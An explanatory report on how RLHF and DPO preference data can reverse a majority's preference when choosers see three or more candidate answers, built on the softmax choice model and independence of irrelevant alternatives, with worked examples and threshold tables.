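# How preference training data degrades as the number of candidate options grows

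## How do people's choices between answers become training data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using recorded choices between its answers. A person, or a model used in place of a person, sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best. A developer then trains the language model to write more answers like the ones picked. The method suits qualities such as tact, clarity or the right length, which are hard to define by a rule but fairly easy to recognise when comparing answers. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, now treats it as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

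Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *RLHF and IIA* that when people choose between two answers to each question, standard training on enough of their choices leads a model toward the kind of answer most people prefer. When people choose among three or more, the same training can lead it toward the kind fewer people prefer.

### What one record contains

Take a user who writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Lambert uses this prompt to contrast two replies. One is blunt: practise the slides, get some sleep, stop overthinking. The other is warm: it opens with sympathy, then suggests one quick run-through and permission to rest. Usually the same model writes both, and this is the base model, meaning the language model as it stands before preference tuning. (It is not quite raw. Developers have normally trained it on example answers already, so that it replies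 to a question and does not merely continue the text.)

A query consists of a prompt and the answers offered to a chooser. The answers form the option set, and n is their number, here two. If the chooser picks the warm reply, the preference record consists of the option set and that choice. Xu and colleagues write it as a pair (Y, y), where Y is the option set and y is the chosen answer. This minimal record does not include who chose, how narrowly, or why. The option set may also contain several answers that the chooser considers equivalent, but the record does not mark them.

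Interfaces for collecting preferences vary. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert shows ChatGPT offering two completions side by side, the Chatbot Arena website adding a button for ties, and image generators letting users pick one picture from several. He also reports that almost everyone in practice trains on pairs, each reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer. Text options are sometimes collected in larger sets. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, OpenAI asked labelers to rank between four and nine completions per prompt. Xu and colleagues point to customer service tools in which a language model suggests several messages to a human agent, whose choice of which to send can serve as feedback. They say the flaw they found is not pronounced in the usual procedure with pairs, so for most current training their result is a reason for caution about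 changing the format.

### From choices to scores

The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number, r(y). Scores and choices are different things, and an assumption has to connect them. The standard one is the softmax choice model, also called the multinomial logit: the probability that a chooser picks an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. For an answer y in an option set Y,

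P(y | Y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), where the sum runs over every answer y′ in Y.

With only two options, i and j, the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(i beats j) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

The Bradley-Terry model was published in 1952. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) write in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that its original purpose was to rank sports teams. The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it.

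Suppose the warm reply scores 0.85 and the blunt one 0. The exponential of 0.85 is about 2.34 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the warm reply is chosen with probability 2.34 / 3.34, or about 70%. Now add a third reply, a joke, that also scores 0. The softmax model gives the warm reply a probability of 2.34 / 4.34, or about 54%, and each of the others about 23%. The odds between warm and blunt are still 2.34 to 1, because the formula keeps them fixed whichever other replies are offered. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and is discussed in the next section.

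Xu and colleagues spell out the standard explanation for this formula. It assumes that each answer has a score shared by everyone, to which each person adds a personal deviation, drawn at random and independently for each answer from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Each person then picks the answer that scores highest for them. Averaged over the population, these choices follow the softmax formula exactly. The independence assumption is important because it implies that knowing somebody is unusually fond of one warm reply doesn't help predict how much they will like a second warm reply that differs only by a comma.

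To fit the scores, the developer searches for values under which the recorded choices would have been likely. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ ln P(y | Y), where the sum runs over all the records.

A record adds little to the loss if the reward model gave the chosen answer a high probability, and a lot if the probability was low. Suppose ten people compare the warm and the blunt reply, and seven pick the warm one. If the reward model scores both replies equally, the average loss per record is 0.69. A gap of 0.85 in favour of the warm reply lowers the loss to 0.61. A gap of 2 raises it to 0.73, because the reward model then predicts an 88% majority and the three records that favour the blunt reply add a lot to the loss. The loss is lowest when the predicted share of choices equals the observed share. For a single pair of answers, the fitted score gap therefore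 measures only the size of the majority.

Real datasets almost never contain ten comparisons of the same two answers. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model, to rank chatbots on a public leaderboard and to train reward models. The leaderboard had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer. The reward model must instead learn from features that recur across many answers, such as warmth, length or directness, and use them to score new answers. If it wrongly learns that people dislike warmth, it will score every warm answer too low.

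Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to put answers in the right order but doesn't need to predict the exact percentage of choosers who will prefer each one, because a developer who wants the best answer only has to know which score is highest. By that standard, a reward model that predicts 60% for an answer preferred by 70% of choosers is still usable, but one that predicts 45% is not, because it ranks the less popular answer first.

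A 70% majority can also come from quite different populations. Sun and colleagues assume that each answer has one true score and that people choose less reliably when two scores are close. Under these assumptions, the warm reply is better and three in ten people chose the blunt one by mistake. Xu and colleagues allow people to differ in what they like, so seven in ten might always want warmth and three in ten might always want bluntness, with nobody making a mistake. Records that compare only these two replies look the same in both cases, but records of choices that also included a second warm reply may differ.

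### From scores to a tuned language model

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Without a constraint, this process would favor any text that scores well, including strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the language model from before this step and subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's.

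Xu and colleagues write the objective for a dataset of m records as

maximise m × (average score of the tuned model's answers) − β × (KL divergence from the base model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible tuned model then has a simple form:

P_tuned(y) is proportional to P_base(y) × exp(r(y) × m/β).

Each answer starts with its probability under the base model, and its score then raises or lowers that probability. Suppose the base model gives the blunt reply 80% of the time and the warm one 20%, with the same gap of 0.85 as before. If m/β is 1, the warm reply rises only to about 37%, so the blunt reply is still more likely. If m/β is 10, the warm reply rises to about 99.9%.

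In this formulation the penalty fades as records accumulate, and a developer with a great deal of data ends up with a model that nearly always writes the highest-scoring kind of answer. That is welcome when the scores are in the right order. When they are not, the same arithmetic drives the model to the wrong kind of answer, and more data only makes the result more extreme. (With a fixed weight in place of m/β the shift would stay limited, though its direction would be the same.)

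Direct preference optimization (DPO) folds the two training steps, fitting a reward model and then tuning against it, into one. It rests on the formula for the best tuned model, which also works backwards. If scores determine the tuned model's probabilities, then those probabilities reveal the scores:

r(y) = (β/m) × ln(P_tuned(y) / P_base(y)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the softmax formula compares them. A developer can put this expression into the cross-entropy loss in place of r(y) and adjust the language model directly until it makes the recorded choices likely. An answer's score now measures how much more probable it is under the tuned model than under the base model. Lambert describes DPO as a simpler way to solve the same problem. It spread quickly among open models from late 2023, after developers found that it needed a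 lower learning rate. DPO still relies on the softmax assumption, and Xu and colleagues prove that the reversal can occur with it just as it can with a separate reward model.

### Three numbers that can grow

"More candidate answers" can mean at least three things, and papers differ in what they mean by letters such as n, N and K. Suppose a developer has the base model generate sixteen replies to the panicking presenter, keeps two of them, and shows those two to a chooser. The option set has size n = 2, and the candidate pool from which the developer picked the pair has size N = 16. The third quantity, which nobody recorded, is the number of different replies of each kind that the model could have produced and that choosers would regard as equivalent. For example, there may be only a handful of blunt one-line replies but thousands of warm paragraph-long ones.

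That last count matters for training methods that score an answer by its own probability under the language model. Xu and colleagues study two of these, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration. Choices between pairs determine the odds between one particular warm reply and one particular blunt reply. If warm replies come in a thousand equivalent wordings and blunt ones in ten, warm replies together get far more probability than their popularity warrants. This can happen with n = 2, and it can favour a kind of answer that most people like less. Reward models and DPO avoid this problem with pairs because their score is not the answer's raw probability.

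The pool size N affects which answers get into the records. A developer with a large pool can pair the best-rated answer with the worst-rated one, and training on such pairs can produce a worse model than training on less extreme ones. Lambert notes that UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, pairs highly rated completions with poorly rated ones. The chooser or the training algorithm still gets only two answers at a time, however large the pool was, so the damage cannot come from having too many answers to compare at once.

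Only n, the number of replies shown, changes the question the chooser answers. When there are two replies, one warm and one blunt, everyone who likes warmth picks the same one. If a second warm reply is added, those people split their choices between the two warm replies, while people who like bluntness still have only one to pick. Xu and colleagues find the reversal for reward models and for DPO only when n is three or more.

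## Why can training favour the answer that fewer people prefer?

The softmax choice model cannot represent choices that split between similar replies. If adding a second warm reply reduces the first one's share of choices, the formula requires the blunt reply's share to fall by the same proportion. Fitting the formula to real choices therefore distorts the scores and can reverse their order.

### Constant odds

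Xu and colleagues define independence of irrelevant alternatives formally as follows. Take two answers, x and x′, and any two option sets A and B that both contain them. Then

P(x | A) / P(x′ | A) = P(x | B) / P(x′ | B).

The softmax formula satisfies this because dividing P(x | A) by P(x′ | A) cancels the sum in the denominator. The resulting ratio, exp(r(x) − r(x′)), does not depend on the other members of A.

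In one example, a language model guessing a person's favourite pet can answer "dog", "cat" or "feline". Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats. When the options are only "dog" and "cat", people choose each half the time, and the softmax model fits this with equal scores. If "feline" is added with the same score, the model predicts that each answer gets a third of the choices, so the share for "dog" drops from a half to a third even though nobody's favourite pet has changed. We would instead expect cat lovers to pick between "cat" and "feline" at random, leaving "dog" with a half and the other two with a quarter each. The odds of "dog" against "cat" would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, but the softmax model requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added.

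Choosing different scores doesn't help. If "dog" scores higher than the other two by ln 2, the formula reproduces the half and the two quarters. But the same scores wrongly imply that "dog" beats "cat" two to one when those are the only options. No single set of scores fits both situations, so scores fitted to one kind of query can give wrong predictions for the other.

Xu and colleagues argue that text is especially prone to this problem because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it. For example, changing the greeting in a warm reply or swapping in a synonym gives the chooser effectively the same reply.

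### From Beethoven to buses

The multinomial logit assumes that the odds between two options are the same in every choice set. R. Duncan Luce started from this assumption in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior* and derived the formula from it, as Rodríguez explains in his lecture notes on statistical models. A developer therefore can't use the formula without the assumption.

Gérard Debreu objected a year later in a review of the book. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) gives his original example, in which the options are a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony with a different conductor. Adding the second version of the symphony should halve the first version's chance of being chosen and leave the quartet's unchanged.

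Economists usually illustrate the problem with commuters who can drive or take a bus. Suppose half of them drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. If the softmax model gives car, red bus and blue bus equal scores, it predicts that only a third of commuters will now drive, even though the repainting gives drivers no reason to switch. Blavatskyy treats this as Debreu's example under a later name, while teaching materials tend to credit the economist Daniel McFadden. For instance, the University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) refers to "McFadden's famous red bus, blue bus problem".

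McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traced his own approach back to Luce and called IIA a "sometimes undesirable property" of the multinomial logit. The same survey shows why people used the formula anyway. Its likelihood function has a single peak, so a computer can find the best fit efficiently. The main alternative allowed a person's tastes for different options to be correlated, but its choice probabilities were easy to compute only for three options, difficult for four or five, and impractical for more. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a correlated model that they considered feasible to compute.

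Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives is easy to confuse with a condition of the same name in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Arrow's condition restricts rules for turning many people's rankings into one collective ranking. It requires the collective comparison of two alternatives to depend only on how individuals rank those two (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*). Luce's condition describes how often people pick things as the option set changes. In the pet example, a head-to-head vote between "dog" and "cat" comes out the same whether or not "feline" exists, so majority comparison of pairs satisfies Arrow's condition even though the choice frequencies violate Luce's.

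If every query shows the same set of options, fitted softmax scores rank the answers by how many people pick each one first. This ranking violates Arrow's condition, because an answer can lose votes to a similar answer and fall behind a third.

### Two groups and three replies

Xu and colleagues show the consequences in a simple population with two kinds of answer and two groups of people, each of which likes one kind. Each person gets a reward of 1 from any answer of the kind they like and 0 from any other. They pick at random among the answers they like, or from the whole set if a query offers none. Xu and colleagues call this a dichotomy model and illustrate it with political commentary, where conservatives and liberals enjoy only their own side's views. This report calls it the two-group model and uses p for the majority's share of the population.

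Suppose 60% of people prefer warm replies and 40% prefer blunt ones. Every query shows the same three replies, two warm and one blunt. People who prefer warm replies split evenly between the two, so each gets 30% of the choices. The blunt reply gets 40%, more than either warm one.

With enough records, the loss is lowest when the predicted choice rates match these. The softmax formula then requires

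exp(r(blunt)) / exp(r(warm)) = 0.4 / 0.3 = 4/3,

and the blunt reply scores higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Now remove one of the warm replies and ask the same people again. The remaining warm reply gets 0.6 and the blunt one 0.4, so the warm reply scores higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. Between the two cases the score gap has moved by ln 2, about 0.69, and changed sign, because of a reply that nobody distinguished from the one next to it.

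Training doesn't keep the scores that were right for pairs because they fit the choices from the set of three poorly. They predict that each warm reply gets 37.5% of the choices and the blunt reply 25%, and their average loss on the actual choices is 1.143 per record. Giving all three replies the same score fits better, with a loss of 1.099, and scoring the blunt reply 0.29 above the warm ones lowers the loss to 1.089. But when applied to a pair, these reversed scores predict that the blunt reply wins 57% of the time, while it actually wins 40%.

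The error comes from the fitted model's assumption that each person's liking for each reply varies independently. The choosers made no mistake. In both the pair and the longer list, everyone who likes warmth picked a warm reply, everyone who likes bluntness picked the blunt one, and warm replies got 60% of the choices. But under the independence assumption, a second warm reply should attract some people who would otherwise pick the blunt one, and two warm replies with the scores from the pair should together get 75% of the choices. The softmax model can account for their getting only 60% only if warm replies are less attractive than they seemed, so training lowers their score.

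*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) calls a training method robust to approximate clones if, informally, adding a near-duplicate of an existing reply hardly changes the learned scores. This is stricter than the corresponding idea for elections, which concerns only the winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, splits the requirement into two conditions. A reply and its near-duplicate should get nearly the same score, and adding the near-duplicate should barely affect the scores of existing replies. The scores in the set of three meet the first condition, since both warm replies score the same, but fail the second.

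### Share shown and share chosen

Real queries don't all show the same three replies, so it helps to have a rule that covers a mixture. Assume, as Xu and colleagues do in their analysis, that the reward model gives one score to all warm replies and one to all blunt replies. Let d be the lead of the blunt kind over the warm kind. If a query shows a warm replies and b blunt ones, the softmax model predicts that the chooser picks a warm one with probability

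a / (a + b × exp(d)).

Training looks for the d with the lowest loss. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives a simple slope:

slope of the average loss = (share of choices that went to warm replies) − (average predicted probability of a warm choice).

At d = 0 the two kinds have equal scores, so the predicted probability of choosing a warm reply is a / (a + b), the fraction of warm replies in the query. The slope at d = 0 is the warm kind's share of choices minus its share of the replies shown.

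Suppose the share chosen is the smaller of the two. The slope is then negative, and raising the blunt kind's lead reduces the loss. As a function of d, the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so that point must lie where the blunt kind is ahead. If the share chosen is larger, the same reasoning puts the warm kind ahead. The fitted model therefore scores the warm kind lower exactly when people choose it less often than queries show it. (Both kinds need to win some choices in queries that offer both, or the gap grows without limit.)

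Xu and colleagues prove one direction of this as a lemma, and the other follows from the same proof. The lemma also gives a loose lower bound on the gap. For the set of three above, it guarantees that the blunt kind leads by at least 0.06, and the actual lead is 0.29.

The comparison that matters, then, is with the share shown, and a majority of the choices guarantees nothing. Winning 60% of the choices is a poor result for warm replies if they make up 67% of what people see. When every query has the same composition, the rule becomes an exact formula:

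lead of the warm kind = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(a / b).

The first term is the true majority, on the scale the reward model uses. The second is an error that depends only on which replies the developer put in the query. For p = 0.6 the results are:

| Replies in every query | Warm share shown | Warm share chosen | Fitted lead of the warm kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 warm, 1 blunt | 50% | 60% | +0.41 |
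| 2 warm, 2 blunt | 50% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 2 warm, 1 blunt | 67% | 60% | −0.29 |
| 3 warm, 1 blunt | 75% | 60% | −0.69 |
| 1 warm, 2 blunt | 33% | 60% | +1.10 |

Four replies do no harm here if they are evenly divided between the two kinds. The error comes from an uneven split, which can't happen in a pair with one reply of each kind. Purdue University's *Nested logit lecture* makes the same point about logit models in general, explaining that a model with only two outcomes can never violate IIA because there is no third option for the odds to depend on. The last row shows that the error can also favour the majority. If the blunt replies outnumber the others, the order is right but the gap is far too wide.

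Queries that show only one kind of reply don't affect the order. If every reply to a query is warm, warm replies make up 100% of those shown and 100% of those chosen, whatever people prefer.

The share shown is an average over queries, each weighted equally, so it can differ from the fraction of warm replies among all displayed replies when queries show different numbers of replies. Suppose half the queries show one warm and one blunt reply, and half show two warm and one blunt. The average over queries is (50% + 67%) / 2, or about 58%. The share chosen is 60%, so the warm kind keeps a small lead in score, of about 0.07. Counting every displayed reply would instead give 60% warm, the same as the share chosen, and would wrongly suggest equal scores.

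In practice, the mix of replies in the queries usually depends on the base model, because it generates them. Xu and colleagues point out that if the base model already tends to produce the popular kind of reply, that kind can make up a larger share of the replies shown than of the replies chosen. Tuning can then make the model favour worse answers, even though it favoured good ones before. How strong the initial tendency must be for this to happen depends on n.

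### Why DPO has the same problem

Skipping the separate reward model, as DPO does, doesn't avoid the error. Xu and colleagues prove that DPO reaches the same result as tuning with a reward model whenever the reward model's loss has a minimum. For any set of scores, the best tuned model has a DPO loss equal to the reward model's loss for those scores. Every tuned model also corresponds to some set of scores. If a tuned model had a lower DPO loss than the one derived from the best scores, its own scores would have a lower loss than the best scores, which is impossible.

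In the example with three replies, DPO must also reproduce choice rates of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Training multiplies the base model's odds of a blunt reply against a warm one by (4/3)^(m/β), where m is the number of records and β is the penalty strength. If m/β is 10, that factor is about 18. A base model that wrote warm and blunt replies equally often would then write warm ones about 5% of the time after training, even though 60% of the population prefers them.

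Xu and colleagues add that the other methods in ΨPO, a broader family that includes both DPO and the standard two-step procedure, have the same problem when queries offer more than two answers.

### When people disagree less, or care about the details

The two-group model assumes that the groups want different things and that nobody cares which of two warm replies they get. Both assumptions are strong, and the reversal weakens or disappears when either is relaxed far enough.

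The order can reverse only when people disagree. If everybody liked warmth, warm replies would win every query that contained one, so their share of the choices could never fall below their share of the replies shown. With two warm replies and one blunt, the order reverses only if the majority who prefer warmth is smaller than two thirds. Larger majorities keep their lead, but the scores understate it. At p = 0.7, for example, each warm reply gets 35% of the choices and the blunt one gets 30%, so the warm kind's score is ahead by 0.15 when it should be ahead by 0.85.

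A 60–40 split can also come from mistakes by people who all agree that warm replies are better. Xu and colleagues show that IIA holds by construction if these people share the same scores and choose at random according to the softmax formula. The warm reply gets 60% in a pair, while in the set of three each warm reply gets 37.5% and the blunt one gets 25%. Training on either format recovers the correct score gap of 0.41. Adding a second warm reply distinguishes this population from the two-group one, where the blunt reply still gets 40%.

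Mistakes avoid this problem only if they are independent from one reply to the next. A chooser who misreads what the user needs may undervalue every warm reply, and the records then look just like those of two groups with different preferences. One person who wants sympathy on some days and bluntness on others produces the same pattern. The problem arises when preferences for the two warm replies are correlated, and disagreement between people is only the most obvious cause of that correlation.

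Training can favour the blunt reply even when nobody is indifferent between the two warm ones. Suppose everyone in the warm group prefers the first warm reply to the second. The choice rates become 0.6 for the first warm reply, 0 for the second and 0.4 for the blunt one. A reward model that can tell the warm replies apart now correctly gives the first one the top score. But it also pushes the second further and further below the blunt reply, although 60% of people prefer the second to the blunt one. A reward model with one score for all warm replies does no better than before. The blunt kind still wins because the warm kind has 67% of the places but only 60% of the choices. Both errors arise because adding the second warm reply doesn't reduce how often people choose the blunt one.

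Preferences about individual replies do help if they are strong enough to draw people across the divide. Someone who generally likes bluntness might find one particular warm reply so well written that they pick it. Xu and colleagues have a more general choice model that covers this case, in which each person leans towards one kind but also has an independent taste for each reply. Say that, in a pair with one reply of each kind, everyone picks their own kind with odds of E to 1. With two warm replies and one blunt, the warm kind's share chosen is

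0.6 × 2E / (2E + 1) + 0.4 × 2 / (2 + E).

This equals two thirds, the share shown, when E is 4, meaning people pick their preferred kind 80% of the time in a pair. The order reverses only above that rate. At 90%, the warm kind gets 64% of the choices, which is below two thirds, so it loses its lead. At 70%, it gets 68%, just enough to keep the order correct.

Another way to relax the assumption is to vary how similar the two warm replies are. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* describes a model that puts similar options into groups, or nests. A parameter runs from 1 for unrelated options to 0 for equivalent ones. In the commuter example, the buses' total share falls from two thirds to one half as the parameter goes from 1 to 0. In the 60–40 population, the same formula lowers the warm kind's share from 75% to 60%. When the parameter is below about 0.42, the warm share is less than two thirds and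 the blunt kind gets the higher score. The reversal can therefore occur even if the two warm replies aren't interchangeable, as long as they compete with each other much more than with the blunt one.

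## At how many options does the learned preference reverse?

In the earlier example, every query had two warm replies and one blunt one. Real queries vary because the base model generates the replies, and some sets are all warm or all blunt. The set size at which the scores reverse then depends on the majority's share of the population, p, and how often the base model writes the kind of reply the majority likes, q.

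### A simulation small enough to rebuild

Xu and colleagues simulate a world with no prompts and 110 possible messages. Ten are of the kind the majority likes, called "warm" here, and 100 are of the kind the minority likes, called "blunt" here. The majority makes up 60% of the population (p = 0.6). The base model writes a warm message 80% of the time (q = 0.8), and messages of the same kind are equally likely. Each warm message therefore has a probability of 0.08 and each blunt one a probability of 0.002.

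For each record, the simulation draws n messages independently from the base model, so the same message can appear twice in a set. It then draws a chooser, who belongs to the majority with probability 0.6 and picks a message by the rules of the two-group model. Every query in a dataset has the same n.

The reward model has two parameters, one score for all warm messages and one for all blunt ones. The tuned language model also has two, each of which raises or lowers the probability of all messages of one kind together. The penalty coefficient β is 1, and each plotted result is an average over 100 independent runs. Only the difference between the two scores affects the loss, so fitting the reward model means finding that one number. Putting it into the formula for the best tuned model gives the final probabilities, so a reader could repeat the calculation in a spreadsheet.

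Reward-based tuning and DPO both produce language models that consistently write warm messages when n = 2 and there are enough records, but blunt ones when the sets are larger. Most people prefer warm messages, and the base model already wrote them four times out of five, so training on the larger sets makes the model less likely to write what most people prefer.

The reversal would still occur if the crude reward model had a separate score for each of the 110 messages. The choosers and the base model treat all warm messages alike, and the loss has a single lowest point, so with enough records all the warm messages would end up with the same score, as would all the blunt ones. The imbalance between 10 and 100 messages also makes no difference, since neither training method uses a message's raw probability as its score.

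*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar flip in a separate simulation. It compares RLHF with the maximal lottery, a rule from voting theory that assigns each option a probability so that no other assignment would beat it on average in a majority vote. When the synthetic preference data covered two options, R and B, the RLHF-trained model gave R a probability near zero and favoured B, the majority's choice. When the data also covered a third option, G, the model gave almost all the probability to R. The maximal lottery gave B a probability close to 1 in both cases. This result independently supports the claim that a third option can overturn a majority's choice. It is weaker evidence about query size, because the experiment changed the number of options in the dataset, while Xu and colleagues keep 110 messages throughout and change only how many of them each query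 offers.

### Where the threshold lies

Only sets that contain both kinds of message affect the order of the scores. In these mixed sets, people choose a warm message with probability p, regardless of how many of the messages are warm. By the rule derived earlier, blunt messages get the higher score when p is below the average share of warm messages shown in mixed sets. The next step is to calculate that average.

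Over all sets, warm messages make up a fraction q of those shown. A set is entirely warm with probability q^n, and such sets account for q^n of that fraction. Entirely blunt sets account for none of it. The mixed sets therefore contribute q − q^n. Dividing by the probability that a set is mixed gives

F = (q − q^n) / (1 − q^n − (1 − q)^n).

The scores reverse when p is less than F. In the simulation with n = 4, about 41% of sets are entirely warm, fewer than 1% are entirely blunt and 59% are mixed. Warm messages make up 66% of the messages in the mixed sets (F), but people choose them only 60% of the time (p), so warm messages score lower than blunt ones.

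Xu and colleagues state this result for sets of three or more, as Proposition 4 for reward-based tuning and Proposition 5 for DPO. If p < F, then as the number of records grows, the tuned model's probability of writing the majority's kind of message tends to 0 and its probability of writing the other kind tends to 1.

The proof first shows that, with enough records, the share chosen settles below the share shown by a fixed margin. At n = 4, this margin is 3.7 percentage points when all sets are counted, including those with only one kind. A lemma then converts the margin into a minimum lead of 0.036 for the blunt kind (the actual lead is about 0.30). Finally, the tuning objective multiplies the lead by the number of records, so the proof needs only a lead above zero. With 1,000 records, even the minimum lead would multiply the odds of a blunt message by more than a thousand trillion.

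The propositions don't require the first kind of message to be the popular one, so the labels can be swapped. Swapping them replaces p with 1 − p, q with 1 − q, and F with 1 − F. The same result then implies that the tuned model converges on the majority's kind whenever p is greater than F. For sets of three or more, F is therefore the exact threshold for p.

The table gives F for several set sizes and base models. A majority smaller than the number in a cell loses.

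| Set size n | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The first row is constant because a mixed pair always has one message of each kind, whatever the base model usually writes. Any majority wins there. In later rows, each added option allows more messages of the kind the base model writes more often, and F rises towards q without reaching it.

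The set size at which the preference reverses depends on the size of the majority. With q = 0.8, a 55% majority loses from n = 3 onwards, a 65% majority from n = 4, and a 75% majority only from n = 8, while a majority of 80% or more never loses.

### Three options are a borderline case

For sets of three, the formula simplifies to F = (1 + q) / 3. With q = 0.8, F is exactly 0.6, which is also the majority's share, p, in the simulation. The propositions require p to be strictly less than F, so they don't cover n = 3 with these settings. Xu and colleagues say the reversal happens with larger choice sets in general, but by their formula it starts at four options here.

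Sets of three did reverse the preference in the earlier example, with the same 60% majority, because every set there had two warm replies and one blunt one. When the base model generates the sets, one mixed set in five has one warm reply and two blunt ones. These sets favor warm replies, which win 60% of the choices with a third of the places. On average, warm replies take up 80% × 2/3 + 20% × 1/3 = 60% of the places in mixed sets. This equals their share of the choices, so the effects of the two kinds of mixed set cancel.

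With unlimited data, the two kinds would get equal scores, and the tuned model would still write warm messages 80% of the time. In any finite dataset, chance leaves one kind slightly ahead. For 1,000 records, the calculated lead is typically about 0.1 in either direction. The objective multiplies this lead by 1,000, so a single run produces a model that writes almost only warm messages or almost only blunt ones, with roughly equal probability. The average share of warm messages over 100 such runs would be near one half, which would not describe any single run.

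A slight change in the settings breaks the tie. Sets of three would reverse the scores if the majority were 59%, but not if it were 61%. A repeat of the simulation at n = 3 should therefore use a different p or q.

Near the threshold, the guarantee that the outcome becomes certain with enough data also matters little in practice. Take a 70% majority with q = 0.8. At n = 5, F is 0.703, so by the propositions the majority eventually loses. But the margin is so narrow that, by a normal approximation, a dataset would need more than 100,000 records for the wrong order to appear in 95% of runs. The reversal shows up much sooner at n = 4 and p = 0.6, where the same approximation gives the wrong order in roughly four out of five runs with 100 records and in over 99% with 1,000. With pairs, 100 records give the right order about 85% of the time, and more records make the right order more likely.

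### Why a good base model makes it worse

In the q = 0.5 column, F stays at one half for every set size. A base model that writes both kinds equally often still produces lopsided sets, but each kind is in the majority equally often, so the errors offset each other. At n = 3 and p = 0.6, the fitted lead of the warm kind would be about 0.46, close to the correct 0.41. A developer who could balance the sampler this way would prevent the reversal at any n, but balancing requires knowing which kinds of answer people disagree about, and real replies don't come with that label.

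The scores also can't reverse if the base model favours the minority's kind, since F is then below one half. They can reverse only if q is larger than p, that is, if the base model writes the popular kind even more often than people prefer it. If so, a large enough set of options will always reverse them. For a 60% majority, the base model has to write the popular kind more than 80% of the time to reverse the scores at n = 3, more than 68% at n = 4 and more than 64% at n = 5.

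A mixed set of n messages can contain at most n − 1 of the popular kind, so a majority of at least (n − 1)/n is safe from reversal with any base model. This threshold is two thirds for sets of three and three quarters for sets of four.

The condition on q is a problem because developers try to raise q, using example answers and earlier rounds of tuning to make a language model write the kind of reply most people want. Xu and colleagues simulate one round of tuning, but their formula can also be applied to repeated rounds. Suppose 60% of people prefer warm replies, and a developer collects sets of four replies from each newly tuned model. New data makes the model warmer while it writes warm replies less than 68% of the time, but makes it less warm above 68%. With pairs, new data would make the model warmer at every stage.

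All these thresholds assume that people always choose their own group's kind when the set offers it. In the more general choice model described earlier, they sometimes choose the other group's kind instead. Under that model, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, sets of four reverse the scores only if people pick their own kind in more than about 82% of mixed pairs.

### How far does the tuned model move?

The scores reverse because the softmax model doesn't match how the choices were made. The trained model's output collapses onto one kind of message for a different reason. The penalty weakens as records accumulate, so any lead, for either kind, eventually makes the model write that kind almost every time. At n = 4 the blunt kind leads by 0.30, which by itself raises the odds of a blunt message by only about a third. With β = 1, 21 records would be enough for that lead to make the model write warm messages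 less than 1% of the time, if so few records could estimate the lead accurately.

A developer could instead keep the balance between score and penalty fixed regardless of the number of records. The next table shows what would happen in the simulated population, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.8. The base model writes warm messages 80% of the time. The figures were calculated from the formula for the best tuned model, assuming unlimited data for fitting the scores, and are not simulation results from the paper.

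| Set size n | Fitted lead of the warm kind | Warm output, fixed coefficient 1 | Warm output, fixed coefficient 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | +0.41 | 86% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | −0.30 | 75% | 17% |
| 5 | −0.50 | 71% | 3% |
| 10 | −0.91 | 62% | under 0.1% |

With a coefficient of 1, moving from pairs to sets of four lowers the share of warm messages by about 11 percentage points, but the tuned model still writes them three times out of four. Very few users would notice that the scores were in the wrong order. With a coefficient of 0.1, the same scores reduce warm messages to about one in six. For sets of four, the tuned model writes both kinds equally often when the coefficient is about 0.21.

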